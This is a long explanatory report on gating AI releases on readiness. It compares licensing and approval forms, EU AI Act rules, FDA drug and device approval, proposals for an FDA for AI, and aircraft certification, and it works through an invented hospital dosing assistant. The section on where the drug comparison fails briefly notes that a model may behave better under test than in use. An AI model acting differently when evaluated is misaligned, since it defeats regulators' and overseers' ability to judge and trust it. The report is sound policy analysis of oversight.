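# Making the release of AI systems conditional on readiness: proposals, thresholds and precedents

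## What it means to make release conditional on readiness

Making the release of AI systems conditional on readiness means keeping a system off the market, or out of wide use, until it or the institutions around it meet a stated condition. No single law or school of thought goes by this name. Such rules, or release gates, appear in licensing bills in the US Congress, China's filing regime, the European Union's product rules, the US review of frontier models in 2026, the step-by-step launches that some developers run on their own, and schemes that borrow from drug approval or aircraft certification.

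Release gates vary widely, from a form that a company fills in to a review in which it must use experimental data to persuade a skeptical agency that can refuse approval.

### Models, compute and what counts as release

A model is the trained core of an AI system. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the system turns an input into an output. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for regulating AI much as governments regulate new aircraft designs, notes that a developer stores the weights in effectively a single file, so copying the file is, for practical purposes, equivalent to training the model. A product such as a chatbot combines a model with other software, and many products can use the same general-purpose model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable of its time.

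Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to produce the weights. Developers can estimate it before training starts, which makes it useful in rules. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. To look for a dangerous capability, testers usually define the behavior they fear and then try to get the model to produce it.

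What counts as "release" is not always clear. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run the model and nobody can recall the copies. But a developer can also use a model internally without releasing it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) note in *Frontier AI Regulation* that developers often do this before launch, and that some models may never go on sale because the developer sells their output instead. The EU's 2024 AI Act partly covers internal use. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, "putting into service" includes a provider's own use of a system for its intended purpose, but the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

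### The six parts of a gate

A permission requirement can apply to a model, a developer, a finished product or a particular use. Anderljung and colleagues distinguish licenses to deploy a model from licenses to develop one, and add that either could apply to the activity or to the company. Koonin, in a Hoover Institution paper, warns against treating the regulation of use and development as one project. Dozens of countries develop AI, and no government can decide alone what capabilities will exist. This objection is stronger against rules about training than against conditions on release, since a government does control access to its own market.

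The trigger determines which AI systems must be shown ready before release. It may be the amount of training compute, a dangerous capability, or a field of use such as policing. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a study of four common proposals for US regulation, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) doubt that model size or training compute will track risk for long. Better methods let smaller models match larger ones, and users can add capabilities after release by training a model further or connecting it to software tools.

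The readiness threshold is the condition a system must meet before release. It can be a pass mark on a defined test, a list of requirements, or an official's judgment that the evidence is good enough. Release can also come with restrictions. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a model that shows no severe risk but leaves significant uncertainty could be released under close monitoring for perhaps 12 months, while one with some dangerous uses could be released with those uses blocked. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026) has six states, from "deployable" to "blocked", and a system can move between them in either direction as evidence comes in.

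The maker of a system often decides whether it meets the threshold. The AI Act lists fields of use in which it treats systems as high-risk, and in most of them the provider checks its own system, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. For biometric systems, which identify or classify people by their physical or behavioral traits, the provider may do so only if it has applied official technical standards or specifications in full. Otherwise a notified body, an outside assessor that the authorities have designated, must take part.

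If a regulator doesn't decide in time, the law determines whether the product can be released anyway. When Congress first required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety, in 1938, it gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to refuse, so a drug could go on sale if the agency was slow. If the law instead bars release until the agency acts, the applicant has to wait. Legislators can also postpone the requirement itself. In July 2026, amendments moved the EU AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. For the systems that the Act lists by field of use, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* page. Until then, providers can sell those systems without the Act's assessment.

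The last part is the duties that continue after release. A system that was ready at deployment can become "un-ready" later, in the words of *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on US military AI. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers repeat a light version of the risk assessment every three months or so and keep the ability to roll a model back quickly. Developers of open-weight models have little ability to roll them back, because they can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

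### License, approval, registration and the rest

It is more useful to sort these gates by whether release without permission is unlawful, and by who has to show what, than by their official names. The US *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how agencies act, defines "license" broadly enough to include permits, certificates, approvals and registrations. Guha and colleagues give the example of pesticides. American companies "register" them, but the regulator weighs costs and benefits in detail before agreeing, so the registration is in substance an approval.

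| Form | Is release without it unlawful? | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|
| License | Yes | The applicant shows that it, or its model, meets the authority's standards. The authority can refuse, and can revoke later. |
| Approval | Yes | The maker submits evidence about this particular product, and a regulator has to accept it. |
| Certification | Only where a law demands the certificate | The maker shows an assessor that a product or company meets a written standard. |
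| Conformity assessment | Yes, for products that the law covers | The maker or an outside body checks the product against legal requirements. |
| Registration | Usually | The company supplies facts. Nobody has to find the product safe. |
| Notification | Yes, if the company stays silent | The company tells the authority what it plans to release and needs no answer. |
| Voluntary review | No | The developer lets a reviewer test the model. The reviewer cannot stop the release. |

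Approval is a strict kind of license that applies to a product and usually relies on experiments as evidence. *Certified Safe* defines approval regulation as a regime in which a firm cannot legally market a product without a regulator's explicit approval, based on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. An authority deliberates before granting a license, while registration, as Guha and colleagues describe it, is closer to ticking a box so that the government knows who is doing what.

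An assessment can also have legal force without outside scrutiny, or the reverse. Under the Act's "internal control" procedure, the provider declares "on its sole responsibility" that its system meets the requirements, according to the text in INNOQ's *Conformity Assessment Procedure*. This assessment is compulsory, but no outsider has to examine the system before it goes on sale. In a voluntary review, outside experts may test the model for weeks, but the developer remains free to ignore them.

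A law can also set safety standards and punish violations afterwards, without setting any precondition for release. Anderljung and colleagues place such enforcement between voluntary certification, which they think is probably too weak for frontier models, and licensing, which they would reserve for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that other rules cannot handle.

### Four things that can be ready

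Most discussion of readiness concerns whether the system works, how often it fails, and what it could help a malicious user do. But an organization may be unprepared to use even a sound system. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026), a study of AI in public services, uses two cases to examine which missing institutional conditions would rule out responsible use of a technically workable system. It identifies five dimensions, including the state of the organization's data and its capacity for human oversight. It argues that some gaps should block deployment and others should only narrow it. The study sets no universal thresholds. This makes the framework easy to adapt but hard to turn into law, because an official who refuses permission needs a specific threshold to cite.

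The people and institutions that supervise an AI system may also be unready. Oversight maturity is the extent to which they have the staff, powers, methods and experience to supervise it. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues judged that evaluation methods for frontier models were at an early stage, and warned that regulators without enough expertise come to depend on the companies they regulate. A year later, Guha and colleagues found that no US agency was well placed or well funded to audit AI.

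Society's readiness depends on its defenses. Anderljung and colleagues want companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences, and they argue that a given model becomes less risky as such defenses improve. If so, an unchanged model could fail a readiness test one year and pass it the next. But a developer cannot hire the regulator's experts or screen other firms' DNA orders, so if release depends on the regulator's or society's readiness, problems the developer cannot fix can delay it.

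### One hospital assistant at four gates

Take an invented case. A company sells hospitals an assistant that reads patient records, answers nurses' questions and suggests drug doses. It runs on a general-purpose model from another firm. Four things are wrong, and nobody knows it yet:

- For about one patient in 2,000, always someone with failing kidneys, the assistant suggests too high a dose.
- The hospital's laboratory software reports creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, in micromoles per liter, while the assistant expects milligrams per deciliter.
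- At night one pharmacist covers the whole building, and nurses accept the suggested doses without a second look.
- In month four the model's developer will swap in a new version, which nobody has tested on doses.

Under a filing rule, the company sends an authority the product's name, its intended use, the underlying model and perhaps a summary of its own tests, and may then sell the product. None of the four faults would prevent the sale. The filing becomes useful later, when a hospital reports an overdose and the authority needs to know who made the product and which model it runs on, but only if the company filed properly. Guha and colleagues cite a study of US clinical trials, whose sponsors must record their results in a federal database. The study found that almost 55% of the sampled trials broke the reporting rules and that officials were reluctant to impose penalties.

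An approval rule would make the company prove that the doses are safe. A regulator who insists on enough kidney patients in the trial will probably catch the dosing fault. This works because the assistant has a definite job. Guha and colleagues contrast crash tests, which imitate real accidents, with general-purpose models, whose full range of uses nobody knows at launch. A regulator who approved only the underlying model might never test it on a kidney patient's case. Approving the assistant still leaves gaps. If the trial hospitals' laboratories all report in milligrams, the unit fault stays hidden, and nurses who know that researchers are watching may check every dose. Whether the new version in month four would need another approval depends on the rule for updates. The AI Act requires a fresh assessment after a "substantial modification", which the European Commission page defines as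 an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The company could well argue that a newer model does neither.

Interoperability approval, meaning permission to connect a product to a shared network or system, is narrower. Testers link the assistant to copies of the hospital's record, laboratory and pharmacy software, send sample messages through, and check that each program reads the others' messages correctly and that none of them breaks. These tests should reveal the unit fault with the first blood results, but they don't catch a dangerous dose sent in the correct format.

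In a staged release, the hospital would start with two wards and 200 patients and widen access only after someone has reviewed the results. Australia's government requires something similar of its own agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 35* calls for phased roll-out and for readiness checks that cover code, model and data together. This is the only one of the four gates that tests the assistant with the real night shift. It would also expose the unit fault, though on real patients.

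Staged release is weak at catching rare faults. If the dosing error strikes one patient in 2,000 at random, the chance of seeing at least one case among 200 patients is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)²⁰⁰, or about 10%. For a 95% chance, the hospital would need roughly 6,000 patients, which is too many for a small first stage, and on average three of them would get the wrong dose. The month-four version goes through the stages only if the hospital treats it as a new release. The hospital could do this by splitting traffic between the current version and the new one, as the Australian standard suggests, so that staff can compare the doses before every ward depends on the new version.

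## Proof before sale: drug approval and proposals for an FDA for AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a company to show, through experiments on people, that a new drug is safe and that it works before selling it. People who want stronger rules for AI cite this model more often than any other, according to *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report by the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the large technology companies. White House officials took up the idea in 2026. Most of these appeals leave out how the system works, what it costs, and how long it took to build.

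### How the burden of proof moved to the seller

The first federal drug law, of 1906, banned adulterated and mislabeled medicines from interstate trade but did not require anyone to test them. In 1937 Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company, made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the liquid's flavor, appearance and fragrance before the company shipped 633 crates, as *Certified Safe* recounts. Nobody tested it for toxicity until doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths. It killed more than 100 people. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered 234 gallons. It could legally seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol, instead of a "solution".

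Congress responded in 1938 with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required evidence that a drug was safe but not that it worked. The Act gave the FDA only 60 days to object.

That 60-day clock nearly let thalidomide through. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell the sedative, already popular in Europe, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer on the case, thought the safety evidence was poor and declared the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. By doing this repeatedly for more than a year, she kept the drug off the market long enough for doctors in Germany to link it to birth defects. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, puts the worldwide toll at 80,000 miscarriages and infant deaths and 20,000 children with deformities, though other estimates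 are lower. *Certified Safe* counts 17 affected births in the United States, where Merrell had given the drug to doctors for loosely supervised trials.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 gave the FDA 180 days to review an application and, more importantly, stopped drugs from being approved just because the agency had not objected in time. They also required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies. Congress applied this rule to older products too, so panels from the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the drugs that had reached the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 the FDA had evaluated some 3,400 of them and judged about three in ten ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for decades, so experience in use had evidently not been enough to get them withdrawn.

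### From the first human dose to the pharmacy

A company starts with laboratory and animal tests. It then applies to the FDA to test the drug in people, and an ethics board reviews the plan. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the FDA stops it, but the company cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it. It makes sense to require less for a small, supervised experiment than for mass sale.

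Three phases of trials follow. The sizes and lengths below come from the Ada Lovelace Institute, and the success rates come from the trade group BIO's study of drug programs between 2011 and 2020.

| Stage | Usual size and length | Main question | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Fewer than 100 people, several months | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients, up to two years | Does it seem to work, and with what side effects? | 29% |
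| Phase 3 | Up to 3,000 patients, one to four years | Does it work, and what harm does it do? | 58% |
| FDA review | Usually six to ten months | Does the evidence support sale? | 91% |

Multiplied together, these rates mean that about 8% of the drugs that enter human trials reach the market. The FDA turns down few of the applications it receives, because most bad candidates have already failed in trials. For the same reason, most of the money goes to the experiments and very little to the decision. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell make this point in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which examines whether FDA-style approval suits AI. They add that companies test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator is harder to convince than their own managers.

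Before a trial begins, the company and the FDA agree on its endpoint, the outcome that will count as success, such as survival after two years. This stops the company from searching the results afterwards for something that improved. During review, FDA staff examine the full data, can inspect the company's records and sites, and sometimes ask an outside committee for advice. The approved label states the indication (the condition the drug treats), the dose and the warnings. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company may not promote it for them.

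Even a trial of 3,000 people will probably miss a harm that affects one patient in 10,000. So companies must report adverse events after launch, and the FDA can order new warnings, demand further trials or withdraw the drug, but it has much less leverage once the drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later their makers had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

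### Approving first and confirming later

In 1992, after years of protest by AIDS activists, the FDA created accelerated approval, a faster route for drugs against serious diseases. It lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, tumor shrinkage can be used in place of longer survival. The company must then run a confirmatory trial.

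The results of those trials are mixed at best. In 2019, Bishal Gyawali, Spencer Hey and Aaron Kesselheim found that confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for 19 of 93 cancer uses that had received accelerated approval by 2017. In 2024, Ian Liu, Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported on 46 cancer uses given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 20 had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life, but the FDA had converted 29 to full approval, in some cases based on another surrogate.

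Withdrawal can also be slow. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, through this route in 2011. The confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the manufacturer fought to keep the drug on sale, and it stayed on the market until 2023. In late 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval and made withdrawal quicker.

This history matters for AI because a benchmark score is also a surrogate for what a model will do once millions of people use it. Even cancer researchers, who have decades of data on how tumor size relates to survival, are wrong fairly often.

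### What the gate costs

A drug regulator can err by approving a bad drug or by rejecting or delaying a good one. The victims of a bad drug can be identified and can sue, but most victims of a rejection or delay never learn that a treatment existed. Officials therefore have a reason to be too cautious.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the second error in 1973. The number of new drugs reaching the US market had fallen from more than 40 a year in the decade before the 1962 amendments to about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman blamed the amendments for most of the fall and estimated that they caused consumers a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases. At about the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that many useful drugs had reached British patients years earlier, a delay he called the "drug lag".

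Critics replied that the decline had started before 1962, that other countries had seen one too, and that a count of new drugs gives a trivial variant the same weight as a breakthrough. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. They found that in the 1960s the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The law therefore probably caused a good part of the decline, but not all of it. Peltzman also concluded that the amendments had saved buyers little money on useless drugs, which is hard to reconcile with the academy panels' later results.

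The lag did not last. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees that fund more reviewers, and in return the FDA has agreed to review deadlines. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that between 2001 and 2010 the FDA took a median of 322 days to approve a new drug, compared with 366 at the European Medicines Agency. But Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times, though the FDA disputed the data.

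The right balance also depends on the disease. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated what chance of approving a useless drug regulators should accept to do the least harm overall. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they arrived at roughly 25%, compared with the customary limit of 2.5%. This kind of calculation requires estimates of how many people would be hurt by approving a useless drug and by rejecting an effective one, and such estimates exist for medicines.

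Fast review also takes money and staff. The FDA had a budget of about $8 billion in 2023, around half of it from industry fees, and employs some 18,000 people, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. Companies can spend tens of millions of dollars on a multi-stage trial, which favors large firms. The AI Now Institute objects to the fee system because it makes the FDA account for its budget to the companies it reviews.

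### AI that already needs FDA clearance

Software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment can count as a medical device, so the FDA has been deciding on AI products for years. It sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, which are low-risk, need no review before sale. For Class II devices, which carry moderate risk, the maker usually shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. Class III devices can do serious harm if they fail, and their makers must prove safety and effectiveness, normally with clinical data. A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate can take a separate route called De Novo.

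The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 entries in July 2025. Most of them read medical images, and the FDA cleared nearly all of them by comparing them with an earlier device, called a predicate. Most of the FDA's experience with AI therefore does not come from anything like a drug trial. Eric Wu and colleagues examined 130 AI devices in 2021 and found that the makers of 126 had tested them only on existing data. Each device resembles its predicate, but small differences can add up over several generations, and the newest device may do a job that nobody examined at the start. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls this "predicate creep".

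Updates are a harder problem. A pill's formula stays the same after approval, while a software maker may want to retrain its product every few months. Price (2017), in *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, argued that the FDA should regulate medical algorithms more adaptively and make developers disclose how they work, so that hospitals and insurers could evaluate them as well. In 2022 Congress wrote one adaptive tool into law, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan along with the device, and the FDA approves both together. Under guidance that the agency completed in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, a plan for AI software has three parts:

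- a description of the changes the maker intends to make,
- a protocol for building and testing each change, with the results it must achieve,
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

Suppose a company sells software that flags strokes on brain scans and expects hospitals to buy a new type of scanner. Its plan could allow retraining on images from the new scanner, provided the updated version still catches at least 95% of strokes on a fixed set of test images that the developers never train on. If the update passes, the company can release it without a new submission. Adding tumor detection would require one. The plan works because the software's task and the measure of success stay fixed while the software changes.

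Other FDA rules have become stricter in some areas and looser in others. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency asks makers of AI devices to document their data, testing and monitoring throughout a product's life. Since February 2026, its manufacturing rules have followed ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices. But in January 2026 the agency relaxed its policy on software that gives recommendations to doctors, so some products that might previously have needed clearance can now be sold without it.

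### Three versions of an FDA for AI

The legal scholar Andrew Tutt made the first detailed proposal in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), before chatbots were a concern. He argued for a single federal agency that could classify algorithms by complexity, set standards for performance and design, and require disclosure. For the most dangerous uses, the agency could forbid sale until the developer had shown that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use and that there were adequate measures against misuse. Tutt thought courts would be too slow because the harms are hard to trace to anyone responsible. He also thought existing agencies would split the work badly, since the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an airplane.

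Tutt's example is a self-driving car that must match the safety per mile of a typical car of 2012. The agency could also approve a system for highways only and penalize its use elsewhere. That would be stricter than drug law, which lets doctors prescribe approved drugs for other purposes.

The death rate per mile driven is about as clear an endpoint as AI offers. Even so, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet of self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A regulator would have to accept crashes or near misses as a surrogate, or let the cars onto the road and count the deaths.

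The Ada Lovelace Institute applied the FDA's approach to foundation models, another name for general-purpose models. It concluded from interviews with 20 experts and a literature review that these models are at least as complex as Class III devices and may be as dangerous. The institute would place an approval gate at the point where a risk can be identified but has not yet spread, which for a foundation model is just before wide release. The developer would submit outside audits, internal tests and results from small, supervised real-world trials. Existing regulators would run a second gate for uses in high-risk fields. Because there are no agreed tests yet, the institute would start with disclosure and exploratory evidence, then set fixed thresholds as standards emerge.

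The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency, and calls "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It thinks the approach fits finished applications best. For a base model, a regulator would have to identify the possible harms in advance, which may be impossible. The institute suggests borrowing instead from how governments handle systemic risk in finance. It would still require developers to document their base models, because nobody can evaluate an application properly without knowing about the model it runs on.

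It also criticizes AI policy for focusing on safety and neglecting efficacy. A regulator can't decide whether a risk is worth taking without evidence of the benefit, and some AI products might fail for lack of that evidence alone. Tests of benefit should also cover the people a product is used on. Patients usually choose to take a drug, whereas employers buy hiring software and use it on applicants, who may not know.

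The two institutes disagree mainly about where to put the gate, and each has a good reason. A dangerous capability in a widely used model can reach thousands of products before any regulator of hospitals or banks sees it, so checking only the products is too late. But a system can be tested against a stated purpose only once it is part of a product. Ada Lovelace's two gates are the natural compromise, though there is still no test that a regulator could use to refuse a model at the first gate.

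### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation works only if the regulator can identify the product and its maker, measure the product's risks, see the tests, and notice when someone evades the rules. Drugs meet these conditions fairly well, but frontier AI falls short on most of them.

A drug's molecule is the same in every pill, so the FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients, but other people can change an AI model after its release, and each change may alter the risk. The regulator then has to decide which versions need fresh approval and whether evidence about one version applies to another. Change control plans help only with changes that the maker foresees and controls, not with changes that other people make to an open-weight model.

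A general-purpose model has no single indication, the specific use for which a drug or device is approved. The Ada Lovelace Institute illustrates device approval with hypothetical software that guides a robotic arm to a vein. The company tests it on 50 patients in each of 15 clinics and has to show 98% accuracy, and a miss is easy to recognise. By contrast, one chatbot may write poems, check contracts and answer questions about chest pain, and its maker may promise nothing specific about any of these tasks. A regulator could approve it for a list of uses, but its users, unlike most patients, need no prescription and can try whatever they like.

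The lack of a settled endpoint is probably the worst of these problems. Toxicologists know that drugs often damage the liver, how to detect the damage and what it leads to. Carpenter and Ezell argue that nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the gravest risks of AI, and that some possible harms may not have occurred to anyone. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, helps only with the dangers the testers think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. These tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug molecule, a model may also behave better under test than in use.

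Finally, blocking sales prevents less harm with AI than with drugs. A drug that fails its trials and is never sold is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a developer can go on using an unapproved model internally, and a thief can copy it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should start earlier, with large training runs. They see some hope for this because the runs are expensive and require huge data centers that a government might be able to monitor, but companies could move to countries with weaker rules.

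### What carries over

None of this proves that approval can't work, and Carpenter and Ezell say explicitly that they are not offering such a proof. Several of the conditions that make drug approval work exist partly because of drug law. The FDA can see clinical trials because companies must register drugs before testing them on people. As the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski has argued and AI Now stresses, researchers know as much as they do about how drugs work partly because companies had to find out in order to sell them. Regulators who wait for a mature science of AI testing before requiring any tests may therefore wait a long time. But drug testing also depended on advances in pharmacology and the statistics of clinical trials, and much of that work happened outside the FDA.

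The incentive also applies to AI developers. Drug companies make most of their money from new products, so they have reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will decide on the next one. AI developers release new models more often than drug companies release new drugs, so the threat of a delay should worry them at least as much. A fine, by contrast, can be too small to matter to a very large firm.

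The case for FDA-style approval is strongest for AI products with a stated job, a known population and a measurable outcome, such as the hospital assistant with its drug doses. For general-purpose models, US drug law is more useful as an example of adding requirements in stages than as a template. It introduced inspection and removal from the market in 1906, then required evidence of safety in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Europe later tightened its own rules, which many observers now consider tougher than the American ones, according to Carpenter and Ezell. A country that regulates first therefore does not always lose out to laxer ones.

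But the sequence took 56 years, and Congress tightened the law after people had died. Carpenter and Ezell concede that this is a poor way to learn about the most catastrophic risks, since a country might not recover from the first disaster.

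## Requirements fixed before testing: aircraft certification applied to AI

Drug approval usually depends on one or two endpoints, while an airliner has to meet thousands of separate requirements. Before the official tests begin, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, agrees with the manufacturer on which requirements apply to the design. This list is called the certification basis. The approach is an attractive model for AI, for which nobody has a single endpoint to propose, but someone would have to write the requirements for AI systems.

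### From application to airworthiness directive

Type certification approves an airplane's design rather than the individual airplanes built to it. According to the FAA's *Type Certification* (2023), the agency's instructions to its staff, the manufacturer briefs the FAA before applying, with special attention to anything new in the design. The application includes a certification plan, which describes the airplane, the requirements the company thinks apply and how it will show that the design meets each one. If the plan suggests that the company doesn't understand how much work certification involves, the FAA should reject the application.

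The FAA and the manufacturer then agree on the certification basis, which is normally the set of standards in force on the day of the application. After that, the FAA adds new policy only to deal with an unsafe feature that it has already ordered other manufacturers to fix. The requirements can be very specific: emergency lights, for example, must stay bright enough for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing.

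If a design has a novel feature that the standards don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it, usually after public comment. These must provide the same level of safety as the existing standards. *Certified Safe* notes that the Airbus A380 needed 32 of them, including one for the stairs between its decks. When companies began to build the main structure of small airplanes from composite materials in the 1980s, the FAA used special conditions case by case for years before adding general rules for composites in 1993.

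For each requirement, the FAA and the company also agree on a means of compliance, which may be a ground test, a flight test, an analysis or a comparison with an earlier design. The plan should ensure that, if everything goes as written, the results will show compliance.

Before an official test, inspectors check that the test article matches the drawings. The company flies its own tests first and reports the results, and FAA pilots then repeat some of the tests. FAA staff review only a small part of the evidence themselves and delegate much of the rest, often to the manufacturer's own employees. The FAA has been writing requirements for decades but still doesn't assume that they are complete. Before it issues the type certificate, it must also find that no feature makes the airplane unsafe, even if the design meets every requirement.

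A separate production certificate shows that the factory can build airplanes that match the approved design. The company can apply for design approval and the production certificate at the same time, but it can't get the production certificate first. AI developers would have less need for this step, because copies of a model's weights are identical.

If a defect appears in service, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying every airplane with that design. In November 2025, a UPS MD-11 cargo jet lost an engine while taking off from Louisville and crashed, killing the three crew and at least 11 people on the ground. Within days, the FAA barred all MD-11s from flying until their operators had inspected them and fixed any faults.

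### One failure in a billion hours

The worse the effect of a failure, the rarer aviation regulators require it to be. The training company Sofema (2024) gives the European limit for a catastrophic failure, one that would typically destroy the airplane, as one per billion flight hours.

Regulators derived the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour from accident rates. At the time, large airplanes had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these began with a failure in the airplane's systems. Regulators required new designs to do no worse, allowing at most one such accident per 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that they then assumed a large airplane has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 100 gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition.

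A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to fly a billion hours, so no test program can check such a rate directly. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If an airplane has two pumps that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The European rules also forbid designs in which any single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

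Software doesn't wear out, so it has no failure rate of this kind. A mistake in the code is in every copy, so a second computer running the same program will fail in the same way. Regulators therefore look at how carefully a company develops its software. Under DO-178C, the main standard, a program's level depends on the worst effect its failure could have.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet |
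|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the airplane | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly heavier workload | About 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |

Software with no effect on safety falls into Level E and has no objectives to meet. At the higher levels, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones, write code for each and test the code against them. They also check that every line of code traces back to a requirement. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program may open the thrust reversers only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, one pair of tests differs only in whether the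 wheels are on the ground, and another only in whether the lever has been pulled.

### Why a neural network doesn't fit

Aircraft manufacturers want to use machine learning for tasks that are hard to reduce to rules. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives the examples of seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path.

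Engineers can easily state the requirement for a network that finds the runway in a camera image, but they can't break it into smaller requirements for each of several million weights. The code that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds, so a single image may execute nearly all of it. The company can then report almost complete test coverage without knowing whether the network will mistake a road for a runway.

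The network's behavior depends heavily on its training images, which take over much of the role of the requirements. If few of the images show snow, the network may fail in winter, even though a code review would find no error. Redundancy also helps less, because two networks trained on similar images will tend to fail on the same inputs. Engineers therefore can't multiply the two failure rates to get the chance that both fail, as they do for pumps.

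*WG-114*, the page of a working group at EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, says AI systems have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". This is a little misleading, because a network with fixed weights will normally give the same answer to the same image every time. The problem is that nobody can reliably predict its answer to an image that hasn't been tried.

### Where the regulators stand

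EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first report, published by SAE International as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examined why engineers can't reliably use the existing standards for AI. The main standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is still a draft. In August 2025 the target date was June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), and EUROCAE now gives 31 December 2026. That would be seven years after the committee was set up, which is a long time for a standard covering components far narrower than a chatbot. An analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, is due in June 2027.

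The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has started to write rules for AI in aviation. On 10 November 2025, it opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to EASA's notice. It covers Level 1, where the AI assists a person, and Level 2, where the two work together, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). It doesn't cover more autonomous systems, which EASA calls Level 3. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit this general framework into the rules for each part of aviation.

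In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely within its "declared operational domain". For the runway network, the domain might be paved runways in daylight with a stated minimum visibility. The company would have to show that its images represent those conditions, test how disturbances affect the network and monitor it in service. This is a sensible substitute for tracing each line of code, but, like approving a drug for a specific indication, it suits a product with a single defined use.

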